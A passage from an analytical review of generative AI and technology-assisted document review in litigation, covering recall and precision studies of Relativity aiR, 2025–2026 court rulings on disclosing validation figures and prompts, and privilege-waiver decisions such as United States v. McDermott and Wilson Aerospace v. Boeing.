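The larger worry is about ordinary use, because Redgrave's paper suggests that lawyers use the tool as the study did, with the tool's reasons visible to the person checking. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend something similar for validation samples. Reviewers first label the documents blind, then look again at every conflict, with the earlier label visible, and log each change. This version is better because it covers conflicts in both directions. A party that follows it should report recall from both passes, since only the first is free of the tool's influence.

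### The reanalysis

In October 2026 Cormack and Grossman published their own analysis of Redgrave's data, arguing that the 88% and the 64% came from different tasks. In the managed review, a document entered the production only if Active Learning queued it and a reviewer then marked it responsive. With aiR, a document entered the production if the tool labeled it responsive. They compared the two tools under each arrangement, still using the expert's labels as the answer key.

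| Recall | aiR | Active Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The tool alone decides | 88% | 97.2% |
| A reviewer must also mark the document responsive | 59.5% | 64% |

The 97.2% should be read with caution because Active Learning had queued 76% of the whole collection, and only about 9% of the queued documents were responsive by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman accept that using Active Learning this way would probably be disproportionate. The second row is more informative. When the same reviewers had the final say, aiR lost its advantage because they rejected about a third of the documents the expert considered responsive, whichever tool had found them. With that team, no tool could have reached more than 64% recall.

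The study gives little reason to think that aiR is better than older software at finding documents. It does show that leaving out the first-level reviewers raised recall, which would matter to a law firm choosing between the two workflows. Redgrave compared workflows that a client might buy, while Cormack and Grossman isolated the software. Cormack and Grossman are right that headlines about one technology beating the other went too far.

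They also tested two methods of their own from the previous decade. Continuous Active Learning, their version of TAR 2, reached the same recall as Relativity's software with less reading when reviewers made the final decisions. Scalable Continuous Active Learning, or S-CAL, trains on a fixed sample and then classifies documents automatically. They trained it on 2,000 documents labelled by Cimplifi's reviewers, leaving out the expert's 1,000. It matched aiR within the margin of error, both with and without the borderline documents. It can also reach recall above 90%, which aiR cannot, and it estimates its own recall and precision at every cut-off. Converting the documents to numerical form took less than an hour, and training and scoring then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

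S-CAL agreed with the expert more than the reviewers who had trained it did. Its overlap with the expert was 36% at the cut-off where its estimated recall and precision were equal, against 32% for the reviewers. The overlap for aiR was 28% when the borderline and error categories counted as responsive, which was necessary to reach 88% recall, and 42%, the highest in the study, when they did not. Cormack and Grossman consider the remaining differences to have little practical significance, which is fair given that the sample had only 73 responsive documents.

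S-CAL still needs the 2,000 labels, which would take 50 to 65 hours at the managed review's pace. That is about three times as much of a lawyer's time as aiR took, but a small fraction of 1,123 hours. Nobody can compare the full costs, because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription covers or what it charges beyond that. Redgrave has also kept its instructions to aiR confidential, so nobody else can rerun that half of the study. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in the results, because they invented the methods that did well.

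Both analyses rest on one collection, one review team and one set of instructions. The heavy publicity around the opioid litigation may also have helped the language model, an advantage it would not have in an obscure contract dispute. The 45,004 documents were a small, non-random part of a 1.4-million-document collection. Keeling attributes aiR's low precision partly to the low richness of 7.3%. If so, precision could be even lower on a larger and sparser collection. With the same error rates at 1% richness, only about one in twenty flagged documents would be responsive.

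### A closed regulatory matter

An earlier Redgrave study, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, used 1,600 emails and other files from a client's closed matter, in which the company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The researchers adapted the original review manual into instructions for aiR and tested these on two batches of 50 documents, revising them after each batch. Two lawyers who had led the original review then divided the 1,600 documents between them and labelled them again.

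| aiR's category | Documents | Responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

Leaving out the borderline documents gives recall of 83.9% (469 of 559) and precision of 84.7% (469 of 554). Counting them as responsive raises recall to 96.2% and lowers precision to 58.4%. An excerpt released before publication gave recall as 89%, but the counts in the final article support 83.9%.

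These results are better than those from the opioid documents, probably in part because of the study's design. The sample was 35% responsive because the team had picked it to include a mix of documents and issues. With the same error rates at 5% richness, precision would fall from 85% to about 35%. The answer key was also less independent. The two lawyers had already settled the disagreements that guided the revisions to the instructions, and the team told them not to defer to aiR's predictions when labeling, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding the predictions. The model was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the study provides little evidence about what newer models can do.

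Its account of where the tool failed may stay useful longer. The team also asked aiR to tag documents by legal issue. For an issue limited to the year 2023, the tool flagged 93 documents and was right about 17, because it could not see the dates stored with each file. For an issue that turned mostly on spreadsheets and charts, it found 13 of the 57 documents that reviewers had tagged. The team stopped using it to tag issues in one type of industry workpaper because the cover pages that explained those papers were separate files, and the tool examined one file at a time.

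Most generative review tools ignored family relationships and file metadata, according to the Journal of Technology Law & Policy article. This gap is often tolerable in responsiveness review but serious in privilege review.

### What anyone has published on privilege

Relativity sells a separate tool for this, aiR for Privilege. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes using it on about 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. A lawyer first goes through every law firm, attorney and outside party that the tool finds in the collection and marks whether its presence on an email supports privilege, breaks it or makes no difference. These decisions take the place of written instructions, and making them took one lawyer nearly two weeks.

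The tool then sorted the documents into categories, some plainly privileged or not privileged and others in between, such as emails to a lawyer that did not seem to ask for advice, or documents with legal jargon but no lawyer. The categories helped the firm decide what to read first, but its lawyer made little use of the tool's written reasons. The firm estimated that it saved about 75% of the cost of having people read everything.

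Arnold & Porter reports no recall, precision or disclosure rate. Relativity markets the tool as favouring recall, and the firm's lawyer wrote that experience bore this out because the first pass flagged documents broadly. Broad flagging shows that precision was low, but it doesn't show how many privileged documents the tool missed. The firm sampled documents that the tool had called not privileged, but it chose them by particular markers of privilege, so the results can't be used to estimate a disclosure rate. If the firm had randomly sampled 3,000 documents about to be produced and found none privileged, it could have put that rate below about 0.1%.

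Such a sample would have to cover both the documents that the tool cleared and the flagged documents that people released. When a tool flags broadly, reviewers release many of the flagged documents. If a tired reviewer releases a privileged email that the tool had correctly flagged, a test of only the documents the tool cleared won't find it. The managed review had the same blind spot, except that here the opponent receives the document.

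Other vendors have published even less. On November 30, 2026, Amazon Web Services announced legal features for its AI workspace, Quick, and told reporters that the features could help lawyers assess privilege. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures*, found no accuracy or error rate for privilege assessment in that announcement or in the one from Epiq, an e-discovery provider that connected its products to Quick. Amazon said that lawyers keep the final decision, but they can't check a document that the software never shows them, so an error rate is still needed. Robinson's site discloses that its founder is an executive at HaystackID, which competes with Epiq.

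ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* examines two benchmarks from 2026 that are less relevant to privilege review than they sound. The vendor DecoverAI mentioned privilege in its paper's title but tested nine models on responsiveness, once each, on 100 documents, of which 27 were responsive. Finding or missing one responsive document changes recall by almost four points. DecoverAI said it was preparing a test with privilege labels, but it still advised buyers to avoid models with precision below 0.75 for privilege work unless a lawyer reviews every flagged document. High precision means fewer documents are wrongly listed in the privilege log, but it does not prevent the disclosure of privileged documents that the model misses.

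The legal services company Percipient gave ten model variants 78 documents to review, code for privilege and log, and experienced lawyers graded the work. Nine of the ten scored within eight points of each other. Percipient published only combined scores, so readers can't tell whether a model did well on responsiveness but badly on privilege.

The closest to a proper test is a 2023 experiment by Baron, Rollings and Oard, summarised by Omrani and colleagues, on the deliberative process privilege, which protects government deliberations. The experiment tested GPT-3.5, given written instructions, against expert labels. The model did about as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is encouraging for a model now several generations old, but the result may not carry over to attorney-client privilege, which depends on identifying lawyers and their clients.

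For attorney–client privilege, researchers could start with the public labels from TREC's 2010 exercise, which people assigned without seeing a language model's answers. Researchers would first have to deal with the labels' poor consistency. The labeled documents are Enron emails, which have been public for so long that they are probably in the training data of most current models, so a good score on them would be weak evidence of how well a model would review a client's unpublished files.

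## What courts require parties to show about generative AI review, 2025 to 2026

Redgrave could calculate a recall figure for aiR because an expert labelled 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's answers. A party receiving documents produced through generative AI review would like a similar figure, and in 2025 and 2026 federal judges, mostly in Northern California, began deciding whether it can have one. Their decisions have depended largely on the protocol, the written plan for searching and producing electronic documents that the parties usually negotiate early in a case and the judge signs.

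### Protocols with validation terms

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued Tesla over its treatment of workers at its factory in Fremont, California. In February 2025 Judge Jacqueline Corley of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the parties' protocol, the *Second Stipulated Order* (2025). Tesla had given notice that it might use TAR or generative AI on the documents left after a keyword search. If either side wants to use such a tool instead of lawyers to review for responsiveness, both must try to agree on the process and on a "statistically sound methodology to determine the recall rate". The party using the tool must disclose enough about it for the other side to negotiate on an informed basis.

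The order names recall as the measure but sets no recall target or sample size. If the talks fail, the parties have to take the dispute to the judge. The order also stops a party from withholding a document it knows to be responsive on the ground that its search missed it. The clause on AI may never have been used. In early 2026, with mediation planned, the EEOC asked the court to suspend the discovery deadlines, according to the trade publication WardsAuto.

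Validation terms don't always need both sides' consent. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California chose between rival drafts of an ESI protocol in a lawsuit by visual artists against the makers of AI image generators. It preferred the artists' more detailed draft (*ESI and Deposition Protocol for Andersen v Stability AI*, 2025). The defendants' draft left out validation. According to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*, the court wrote that a protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures".

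The most demanding terms so far come from a suit against the chip company Cerebras, where Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered an agreed protocol on July 7, 2026. Its provisions on AI, as eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes them, require a party to disclose:

- the model, its version and where it runs
- how the party chose the documents for AI review, including any earlier filtering
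- the types of document the AI can't handle, and how people will review those
- every prompt, with any later change marked up and sent to the opponent within three business days

The party must also sample about 2,400 of the documents that the AI rejected, enough for 95% confidence with a two-point margin of error. The parties expect elusion of no more than 3%.

That ceiling is the weak part, because a review can have low elusion and still have poor recall. The managed review in the Redgrave study would have barely passed, even though it missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

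Illman had faced this question in a 2024 copyright case against OpenAI, where the parties disagreed over whether to test a search by recall or by elusion, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 3,400 documents. OpenAI proposed 95% confidence and a margin of five points, which requires 385.

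### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The leading contested ruling comes from a lawsuit in which LinkedIn Premium subscribers accuse the company of monopolising its market and overcharging them. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) explains that reports date the order differently because Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler signed it on June 30, 2026 and the court filed it on July 1.

On May 15, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would run 25 search strings over its files and then use aiR to remove non-responsive documents from the results. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn said that nobody had trained aiR on labelled documents, that aiR rather than a lawyer was deciding which documents were responsive, and that people were checking samples from each of aiR's categories.

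Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request to forbid the keyword step and make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees whose documents it had agreed to search. She also refused their request for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's predictions.

She noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the 25 keyword strings were too narrow. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, so dropping the strings would have sent several terabytes through aiR. She told the parties to discuss the strings and left the plaintiffs free to raise the issue again. This part of the ruling seems reasonable, although a sample of documents that matched no string, like the one Johnston had ordered in *Rockford*, would have tested the strings for far less money than the plaintiffs' proposal.

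Beeler's decision not to order LinkedIn to disclose the figures is more debatable. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes both of her grounds. First, the parties' protocol required a party to disclose only that it intended to use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out non-responsive documents. Beeler treated aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so LinkedIn had done more than the protocol required. Second, the plaintiffs were seeking "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how an opponent searched rather than about the facts of the case. Courts disfavour this and require the requesting party to show a "specific deficiency". The only deficiency the plaintiffs alleged was that the search strings had left 204,444 documents for aiR to review, and Beeler held that the number alone did not prove one.

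Beeler was right about the number, but the plaintiffs could still have learned a good deal from the elusion estimate, because they would have had the production and already knew the size of the pile. Suppose LinkedIn produced 20,000 documents, all responsive. Recall over the pile would be about 92% if 1% of the other 184,444 documents were responsive, and about 68% if 5% were. LinkedIn was already sampling each category, so if it drew its samples at random, it could have calculated elusion at almost no extra cost. Beeler's concern about expense applied much more to the keyword request than to this one.

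Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. He notes that neither the plaintiffs nor the judge questioned that use, which makes the order weak authority on the point. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes it as nonprecedential and tied to its record. Peck, now a lawyer at DLA Piper, sees the order as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*, in which he was the judge. It is a step back on transparency, however, since he approved the *Da Silva Moore* plan partly because MSL was open about its labels. He still advises parties to measure recall, precision and elusion even when they can't be compelled to disclose the results.

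### FTC v. Uber

On July 2, 2026, in the same court, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to open part of its document review to inspection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Uber of tricking consumers into its paid subscription service. Uber was using TAR with a recall target of 75%. It first produced about 18,000 documents, which it described as a quarter of the total. The FTC calculated that Uber would produce only about 72,000 in all and called that figure "shockingly low". Uber answered that its estimate had left out Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000.

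Hixson refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, as the FTC had asked, because production was due in 11 days, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He did not say whether 75% was high enough. He granted the FTC's request for a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive when they first trained the software.

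Hixson wrote that parties using TAR sometimes exchange training sets and then validation results, so that each can check how the other judges responsiveness and bring disputes to the judge. Uber and the FTC had exchanged neither, so the FTC could not check how Uber was judging responsiveness. The reviewers were marking only about 10% of documents responsive. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, while the FTC attributed it to a narrow reading of its requests. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," Hixson wrote. If the sample showed that the reviewers were training the software badly, he could order Uber to retrain it.

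The sample mattered more to the FTC than the higher recall target. Suppose reviewers correctly marked 100 of 1,000 documents responsive, and a sample of 300 of the other 900 contained 30 more responsive documents. About 90 of those 900 would then be responsive, so the reviewers would have found only 53% of the responsive documents. Software trained on their decisions that reached 75% recall by their standard would find about 39% of the documents responsive by the FTC's standard. A target of 85% would raise that only to about 45%.

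Uber had cited *Winfield* to argue that the training documents were protected work product because the choice of labels reveals lawyers' thinking. Hixson pointed out that Parker had ordered exactly this kind of sample in *Winfield*. He added that if labelling a document non-responsive makes it work product, labelling it responsive must do the same, and no party would ever have to produce anything. That answers the claim Uber made, but it would be a weaker answer if the FTC had asked for examples picked by lawyers instead of a random sample, since the selection itself might show what they thought important.

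Uber wanted the sample drawn from the software's output instead. That would have tested more of the review, but it had to wait until production ended on July 13, while Uber could deliver a sample of the first training set by July 10. Hixson chose the training-set sample because it was faster, so the FTC learned how Uber's reviewers had labelled documents at the start, but not what the finished review had missed.

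### Why the two rulings differ

The LinkedIn case had a protocol that said what a party using TAR must disclose, and LinkedIn had complied with it. The Uber case had no transparency terms, according to the e-discovery software vendor DISCO, so Hixson had no agreed limit to enforce. The FTC also made a more specific complaint, that the definition of responsiveness was too narrow, and asked for the few documents that could confirm this or rule it out. The parties had exchanged no validation figures, so the FTC had no other way to check.

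The complaints were closer in quality than they might seem. The FTC's case also rested on counts that seemed low, and Uber disputed its arithmetic. Under Beeler's test, Uber could have argued with some force that a 10% rate is no more a "specific deficiency" than a set of 204,444 documents. Hixson treated a plausible doubt as a reason to collect data, while Beeler wanted evidence of a fault first.

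The protocol is a better explanation, but not an entirely satisfying one, because a clause requiring notice of TAR doesn't necessarily mean the parties gave up the right to ask for anything else. ACEDS points out that the LinkedIn protocol dates from 2023 and was not written with AI review in mind, and that the parties never tried to amend it. ACEDS also contrasts Beeler's ruling with the Cerebras protocol, treating them as opposite instincts in the same court. That contrast is too strong, because Illman signed terms that both sides had accepted, while Beeler was deciding a dispute.

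Hixson's remedy does not apply directly to generative AI because a tool like aiR has no training labels to sample. The closest equivalent is a random sample of the documents that the model rejected. That would be more useful to a requesting party because it shows how the tool handled the party's own requests.

### The dispute over disclosing validation figures

Since the early cases on technology-assisted review (TAR), judges have disagreed about what parties must show. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2017) divided the rulings on disclosing training and validation sets into those that encouraged disclosure, those that did not require it, and one that required it.

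Producing parties start from the principle that the party holding the documents knows best how to search them. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in the Paul Weiss article *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, apply this principle to any review method, so a party that wants to audit its opponent must first have evidence that responsive material is missing. The lawyer who signs the response has also certified a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g), and Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* argues that adding AI review to well-negotiated search terms easily satisfies that duty. Disclosing validation figures can lead to expensive disputes even when the figures are easy to produce. A recall estimate depends on who labelled the sample and how strictly, so an opponent who receives one can dispute hundreds of labels that have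 no bearing on who should win the case. Few parties that used keywords or contract lawyers ever had to report an error rate.

Requesting parties reply that the test is circular. They have to show that documents are missing, but those documents are on the other side's servers, and the court has refused them the figure that would reveal the gap. Evidence on human searchers supports them. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had unlimited access to their own system and still did not notice that they had missed most of the relevant documents. An opponent who sees only the production is in a worse position to notice. A producing party can also be sincerely wrong, since the managed review in the Redgrave study had passed its own check with a perfect score.

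Requesting parties have the better argument when they ask for a single test at the end of review. Labelling 2,400 documents would take 60 to 77 hours at the pace of the managed review in the Redgrave study, which is little time in a case with terabytes of files. Reporting the counts with the recall estimate would also leave less to dispute than a percentage alone. Their case is weaker for their other usual requests. For instance, knowing how many people checked aiR's predictions would not have helped the LinkedIn plaintiffs learn what aiR missed.

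Lawyers on both sides now advise parties who want such figures to write the disclosure terms into the protocol. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), which welcomes the LinkedIn ruling, recommends this, as does ACEDS. The approach works for a requesting party with something to trade, but one with few documents of its own has less to offer and would need a judge willing to impose the terms, as the court did for the artists in the Stability AI case.

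### Prompts

The prompts given to a language model resemble the manual that lawyers write for human reviewers, which courts generally protect as work product. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Paul Hastings, describes it as unsettled whether prompts have the same protection. The parties in the Cerebras case agreed to exchange their prompts.

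A Connecticut court has since decided the question for expert witnesses. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case over a fuel terminal, the foundation's expert was the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. Her research assistant used GPT-4o to filter the documents for her to read. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Judge Vernon Oliver upheld an order to disclose the prompts. He ruled that prompts used to pick an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions, which Rule 26 requires her report to include. The foundation had told its opponent that it had not stored its experimental prompts. It has until December 18 to comply with the order.

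The ruling does not cover prompts that lawyers write to find responsive documents, because the duty to state the basis for an opinion applies to witnesses. But it gives lawyers a practical reason to save every version of their prompts, since a party that has lost them can neither show what instructions it tested nor rerun the review.

Judges also restrict how parties share confidential documents with AI tools. On December 2, 2026, Kansas magistrate judge Jennifer Wieland ruled against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark suit by Airbnb. Tillman had given an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the safeguards required by the protective order. According to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, Tillman argued that nothing had been uploaded because the files stayed on his own drive.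 Wieland held that giving the agent access counted as submitting them. A party that wants to test its opponent's production with a language model therefore has to check the protective order first.

Rules outside the federal courts are still forming. California's Senate Bill 574 takes effect in January 2027, and Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) includes disclosure of AI-assisted discovery review among its topics for litigation teams. Whittaker's *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, suggests that the reasoning in the LinkedIn case may resonate with lawyers in England.

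### Reasons, summaries and the privilege log

Every figure in these disputes measures labels, but a language model also writes explanations and can give a bad reason for a correct label. According to Berman and colleagues, aiR gives each document a score, an explanation, and a passage arguing against its own prediction. Recall and precision would be the same if every explanation were wrong. The people checking the samples may read the explanations, and Cameron objected that in the Redgrave study a persuasive one might change a checker's mind whether or not it was sound. Testing the explanations would take a separate exercise, in which a lawyer labels a random sample of documents blind and then grades the tool's reasons or summaries against the text.

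The gap is most serious in privilege logs, where the opposing party sees only a written description of each document. If a model describes a business email as a request for legal advice, a lawyer who relies on that description to check the privilege label might even count the label as correct.

Under the December 2025 amendments to the federal civil rules, the parties' discovery plan now covers how they will describe withheld documents (Rule 26(f)(3)(D)), and the judge can include those terms in the scheduling order (Rule 16(b)(3)(B)(iv)). Neither rule requires any test of accuracy, so a requesting party that wants a lawyer to check a random sample of AI-made privilege claims has to ask for it at this early stage.

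The Tesla protocol came ten months before the amendments, but it shows what parties can settle early. It requires logs as searchable files within 45 days after the underlying discovery responses are due. It also excuses both sides from logging certain material created after the formal charge that preceded the lawsuit, such as messages solely among Tesla's in-house and outside lawyers. This avoids much unnecessary work, since almost all such messages will be privileged. But if a screen wrongly puts an ordinary business email in an unlogged category, the opponent gets neither the email nor a log entry to challenge. A sample of the withheld documents would have to include the unlogged ones to catch the mistake.

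## Disclosure failures in the 2026 rulings

Sampling the withheld documents protects the requesting party. When a privilege screen instead misses a privileged document, the opponent receives it, and the producing party has to persuade a judge that it was careful enough to keep the privilege. Several parties tried to do so in 2026, and the most damaging failure was Arena's in *United States v. McDermott*.

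### Arena's 5,400 privileged documents

The investment firm Arena lent Max McDermott $10 million in 2022 for his real estate companies. It later accused him of diverting the money, sued him in state court and reported him to federal prosecutors. The prosecutors asked Arena for relevant documents that weren't privileged, and in December 2024 it voluntarily sent about 22,000.

Arena's outside counsel had a long list of privilege terms, but it would also have matched emails between the two sides' lawyers, which weren't confidential. To keep those emails in the production, counsel told the e-discovery vendor to mark a document non-privileged if it contained both a privilege term and one of seven other terms, including "McDermott", the names of his lawyers and the name of an Arena lawyer.

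The instruction released the emails between the two sides, but it also released thousands of emails from two years of litigation in which Arena and its own lawyers discussed McDermott. About 1,900 were exchanges with the law firm running the privilege review. In all, about 5,400 of the released documents, or 24%, were privileged.

Judge Subramanian held that Arena should have foreseen this. Maura Grossman, McDermott's expert, told him that the instruction inverted the usual approach. A keyword list normally picks out documents to withhold, so an overly broad list means more reading. Arena's rule picked out documents to release, so every extra match risked disclosing a privileged email. Counsel could have told the vendor to search only the address fields for the seven terms. The law firm Steptoe thinks the rule might have been sensible as an intermediate step to set documents aside for someone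 to read.

Arena learned of the problem fourteen months later. Prosecutors had indicted McDermott and given him the documents, and he wanted to use eleven of them in parallel civil litigation. Within 24 hours of hearing this, Arena demanded its documents back. Subramanian did not decide whether that was prompt enough, because a party that fails any condition of Rule 502(b) loses.

A Rule 502(d) order could have made Arena's carelessness irrelevant, but Arena had no obvious federal judge to ask for one because its lawsuit was in state court and the criminal case did not yet exist. It relied instead on a sentence in its cover letter stating that mistaken disclosures would not waive any protection. Subramanian called the sentence boilerplate and doubted that it counted as a step to prevent disclosure.

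### A sample of fifty

Emails from the time show that a lawyer asked for a "50-doc sample" of the documents marked non-privileged, for a quick check. Arena filed no declaration from that lawyer saying they had read the sample. The senior lawyer who supervised the production filed a declaration but did not claim to have looked at any of the documents after the faulty instruction went in. Subramanian concluded that the reviewing lawyer was badly trained or supervised, had not done the check, or both, and that any of these was unreasonable.

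The arithmetic supports him. If 24% of the documents were privileged, Grossman would have expected about 12 privileged documents in a random sample of 50. The chance of finding none in the sample is 0.76 to the fiftieth power, or about one in a million. Even a reader who recognised only half of the privileged documents would have missed them all about once in 600 samples. These figures assume that the vendor drew the sample at random, which the ruling does not mention.

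The same sample would have been nearly useless against an ordinary error rate. Grossman recommended 2,400 documents for a production of this size, and the difference shows when fewer documents are privileged:

| Share of the 22,000 that is privileged | Number released | Chance that 50 contain none | Chance that 2,400 contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 5,400 | one in a million | practically zero |
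| 5% | 1,100 | 8% | practically zero |
| 1% | 220 | 60% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 22 | 95% | 8% |

If a lawyer had carefully read the 50 sampled documents and found none that were privileged, Arena could have been 95% confident only that it was releasing fewer than about 1,300 privileged documents. Finding none in a sample of 2,400 would have lowered that limit to about 26. At the $5 a document that MSL expected to pay in *Da Silva Moore*, reviewing 2,400 documents would have cost $12,000, compared with $250 for 50.

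A sample of 50 documents is a reasonable way to detect a broken screen, but it gives only weak evidence that a screen works. Subramanian did not have to decide whether 50 would have been enough, because the failure was so large that almost any honest check would have found it. Arena was also under no deadline, and some of the files belonged to senior executives, which Grossman thought called for extra care.

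### How high a rate is too high

Arena argued that no one can review a large collection without some errors. Subramanian accepted that, but compared Arena's 24% with earlier cases that McDermott's lawyers had collected. In each case, the court counted the disclosures in favour of waiver.

| Case | Privileged material released | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SEC v. Badian* (2009) | Party's reduced claim: 260 of 67,000 documents | "a bit more than 5%", or 0.4% on the reduced claim |
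| *Inhalation Plastics* (2012) | 347 of about 7,500 pages | 4.6% |
| *Kilopass* (2012) | More than 1 document in 50 | Over 2% |
| *Washington Prime* (2024) | 119 of 9,640 pages | 1.2% |
| *Marrero Hernandez* (2006) | 2,000 of 400,000 pages | 0.5% |
| *Amgen* (2000) | About 200 of 70,000 documents | 0.3% |

The lowest figures are under the 1% that Grossman gave as the usual ceiling for a properly checked production, so a party could meet that standard and still lose its privilege. The list is one-sided, though, because McDermott's lawyers were looking for waivers. Levi Strauss kept its privilege after releasing 22 documents among about 16,000 pages. Some courts counted pages and others counted documents, and a single long memo can change a rate measured in pages.

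Subramanian based his ruling on the instruction and the missing check. He wrote that the ratio "signals a deeper failure to take reasonable precautions", but he did not treat any rate as decisive. He used the number better than the district judge in *Felman*, who inferred carelessness from the counts alone.

Arena also pointed out that it had told counsel to withhold privileged material, supplied the search terms, had a vendor run them and sent the cover letter. Subramanian accepted each step as reasonable but read the rule as requiring "steps that are reasonable in the aggregate". He reasoned that otherwise any party that hired a lawyer and a vendor would be protected. He compared Arena to a skydiver who checks the helmet, the plane and the weather, but takes a pack from a corner strewn with used ones without checking it for a parachute. Arena also could not blame its lawyers, because a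 client can lose the privilege through its lawyers' negligence.

### Wilson Aerospace v. Boeing

A much lower rate also led to a waiver of privilege in February 2026, in a ruling quoted in Berman's *Privilege Waived Because Pre-Production Measures Were Not Shown to Be Reasonable*. Wilson Aerospace, which accuses Boeing of misappropriating trade secrets, had to give Boeing the contents of a hard drive. In November 2025, a month after the agreed date, Wilson told Boeing that a batch of the documents was "probably privileged". It delivered 31,393 documents later that day anyway.

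Within three business days, Boeing found 181 documents that looked privileged, most of them in folders called "Lawsuit" and "Lawsuit Research". Wilson took about two weeks to name any document it wanted back. After Boeing asked the court to find waiver, Wilson claimed privilege over 576 documents, about 1.8% of the production.

Wilson's evidence of care was a passage in its brief describing a "second layer" of filters, with terms for lawyers' names, email addresses, law-firm domains and "other indicators". It gave no sworn account of the filters, and the court was not sure anyone had run them, since Wilson had produced documents written by lawyers. Wilson had also refused to tell Boeing the search terms, claiming they were work product. The court knew of no authority for that position.

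The judge noted that adding basic terms such as "attorney client" or "privilege" would have caught at least 82 of the 576 documents. That is a fair criticism, but those terms might still have missed most of the documents. Reading a random sample of the output would have been a better check. A sample of 200 documents would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one privileged document, and reading it would have taken roughly a day.

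Although other parties lost, in March 2026 a Delaware bankruptcy judge let the telecommunications company Ligado take back emails it had accidentally given Boeing (Geoghegan, 2026, *Ligado Can Claw Back Emails In Ch. 11 Discovery With Boeing*).

### No ruling yet on a failed AI screen

Arena and Wilson both relied on search terms, not AI. As of early December 2026, no reported decision appears to have ruled on whether a party loses its privilege when an AI privilege screen lets documents through.

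The reasoning in both cases would probably apply to AI review too. Subramanian asked whether counsel should have foreseen the errors and whether anyone had checked the output, and neither question depends on the software. A language model might well have recognised many of Arena's emails as privileged, since the firm called them privileged on their face. But it could also repeat Arena's mistake. With Relativity's privilege tool, for example, a lawyer's wrong decision about one outside party could affect every email that names that party.

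Lawyers tend to regard their prompts for AI screens as work product, but a party that wants to prove it took reasonable steps has to show the judge those steps. If courts treat prompts as the *Wilson* court treated search terms, a party may have to disclose its prompts or lose its privilege.

### How far a Rule 502(d) order protects

Wilson had a court-approved protective order with a clawback clause. The clause required a log of the documents within seven days of a clawback notice, and the court held that Wilson had not followed it, so Rule 502(b) applied. Two disputes involving Amazon show that much also depends on the wording.

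In *De Coster v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust class action in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Amazon sought the return of three documents that the plaintiffs had cited in a motion. Amazon had originally withheld all three. After the plaintiffs challenged its privilege claims, more than 200 lawyers took part in a second review of nearly 140,000 log entries, and Amazon released the three documents, one with redactions.

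The parties' 2023 protocol contained a Rule 502(d) clause under which producing a document did not waive privilege, but their 2024 protective order covered "inadvertently" produced documents and invoked Rule 502(b). Judge Chun held that the later, more specific order governed documents that Amazon had reviewed for privilege. He found that the production was intentional because lawyers had considered each document and marked it for production.

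Amazon argued that a reviewer had made a wrong call, which a consistency check then copied to duplicates of the document. Awkwardly, under the ruling, the more carefully lawyers read a document, the harder it becomes to call its release a mistake. Amazon asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to step in, but in *In re Amazon.com, Inc* (2025) the court refused because the company had not shown a "clear and indisputable right" to that remedy. That test is very demanding, so the refusal does not mean that the appeals court agreed with Chun.

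In September 2025 the same judge reached the opposite result in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Amazon. The order in that case covered production "whether inadvertent or otherwise" and provided that Rule 502(b) did not apply, as the law firm Fredrikson explains. Amazon could therefore take back released documents after a second review, even though the plaintiffs suspected it was doing so because it disliked the testimony about them. Chun granted two of Amazon's three categories of clawback requests, according to eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests* (2025).

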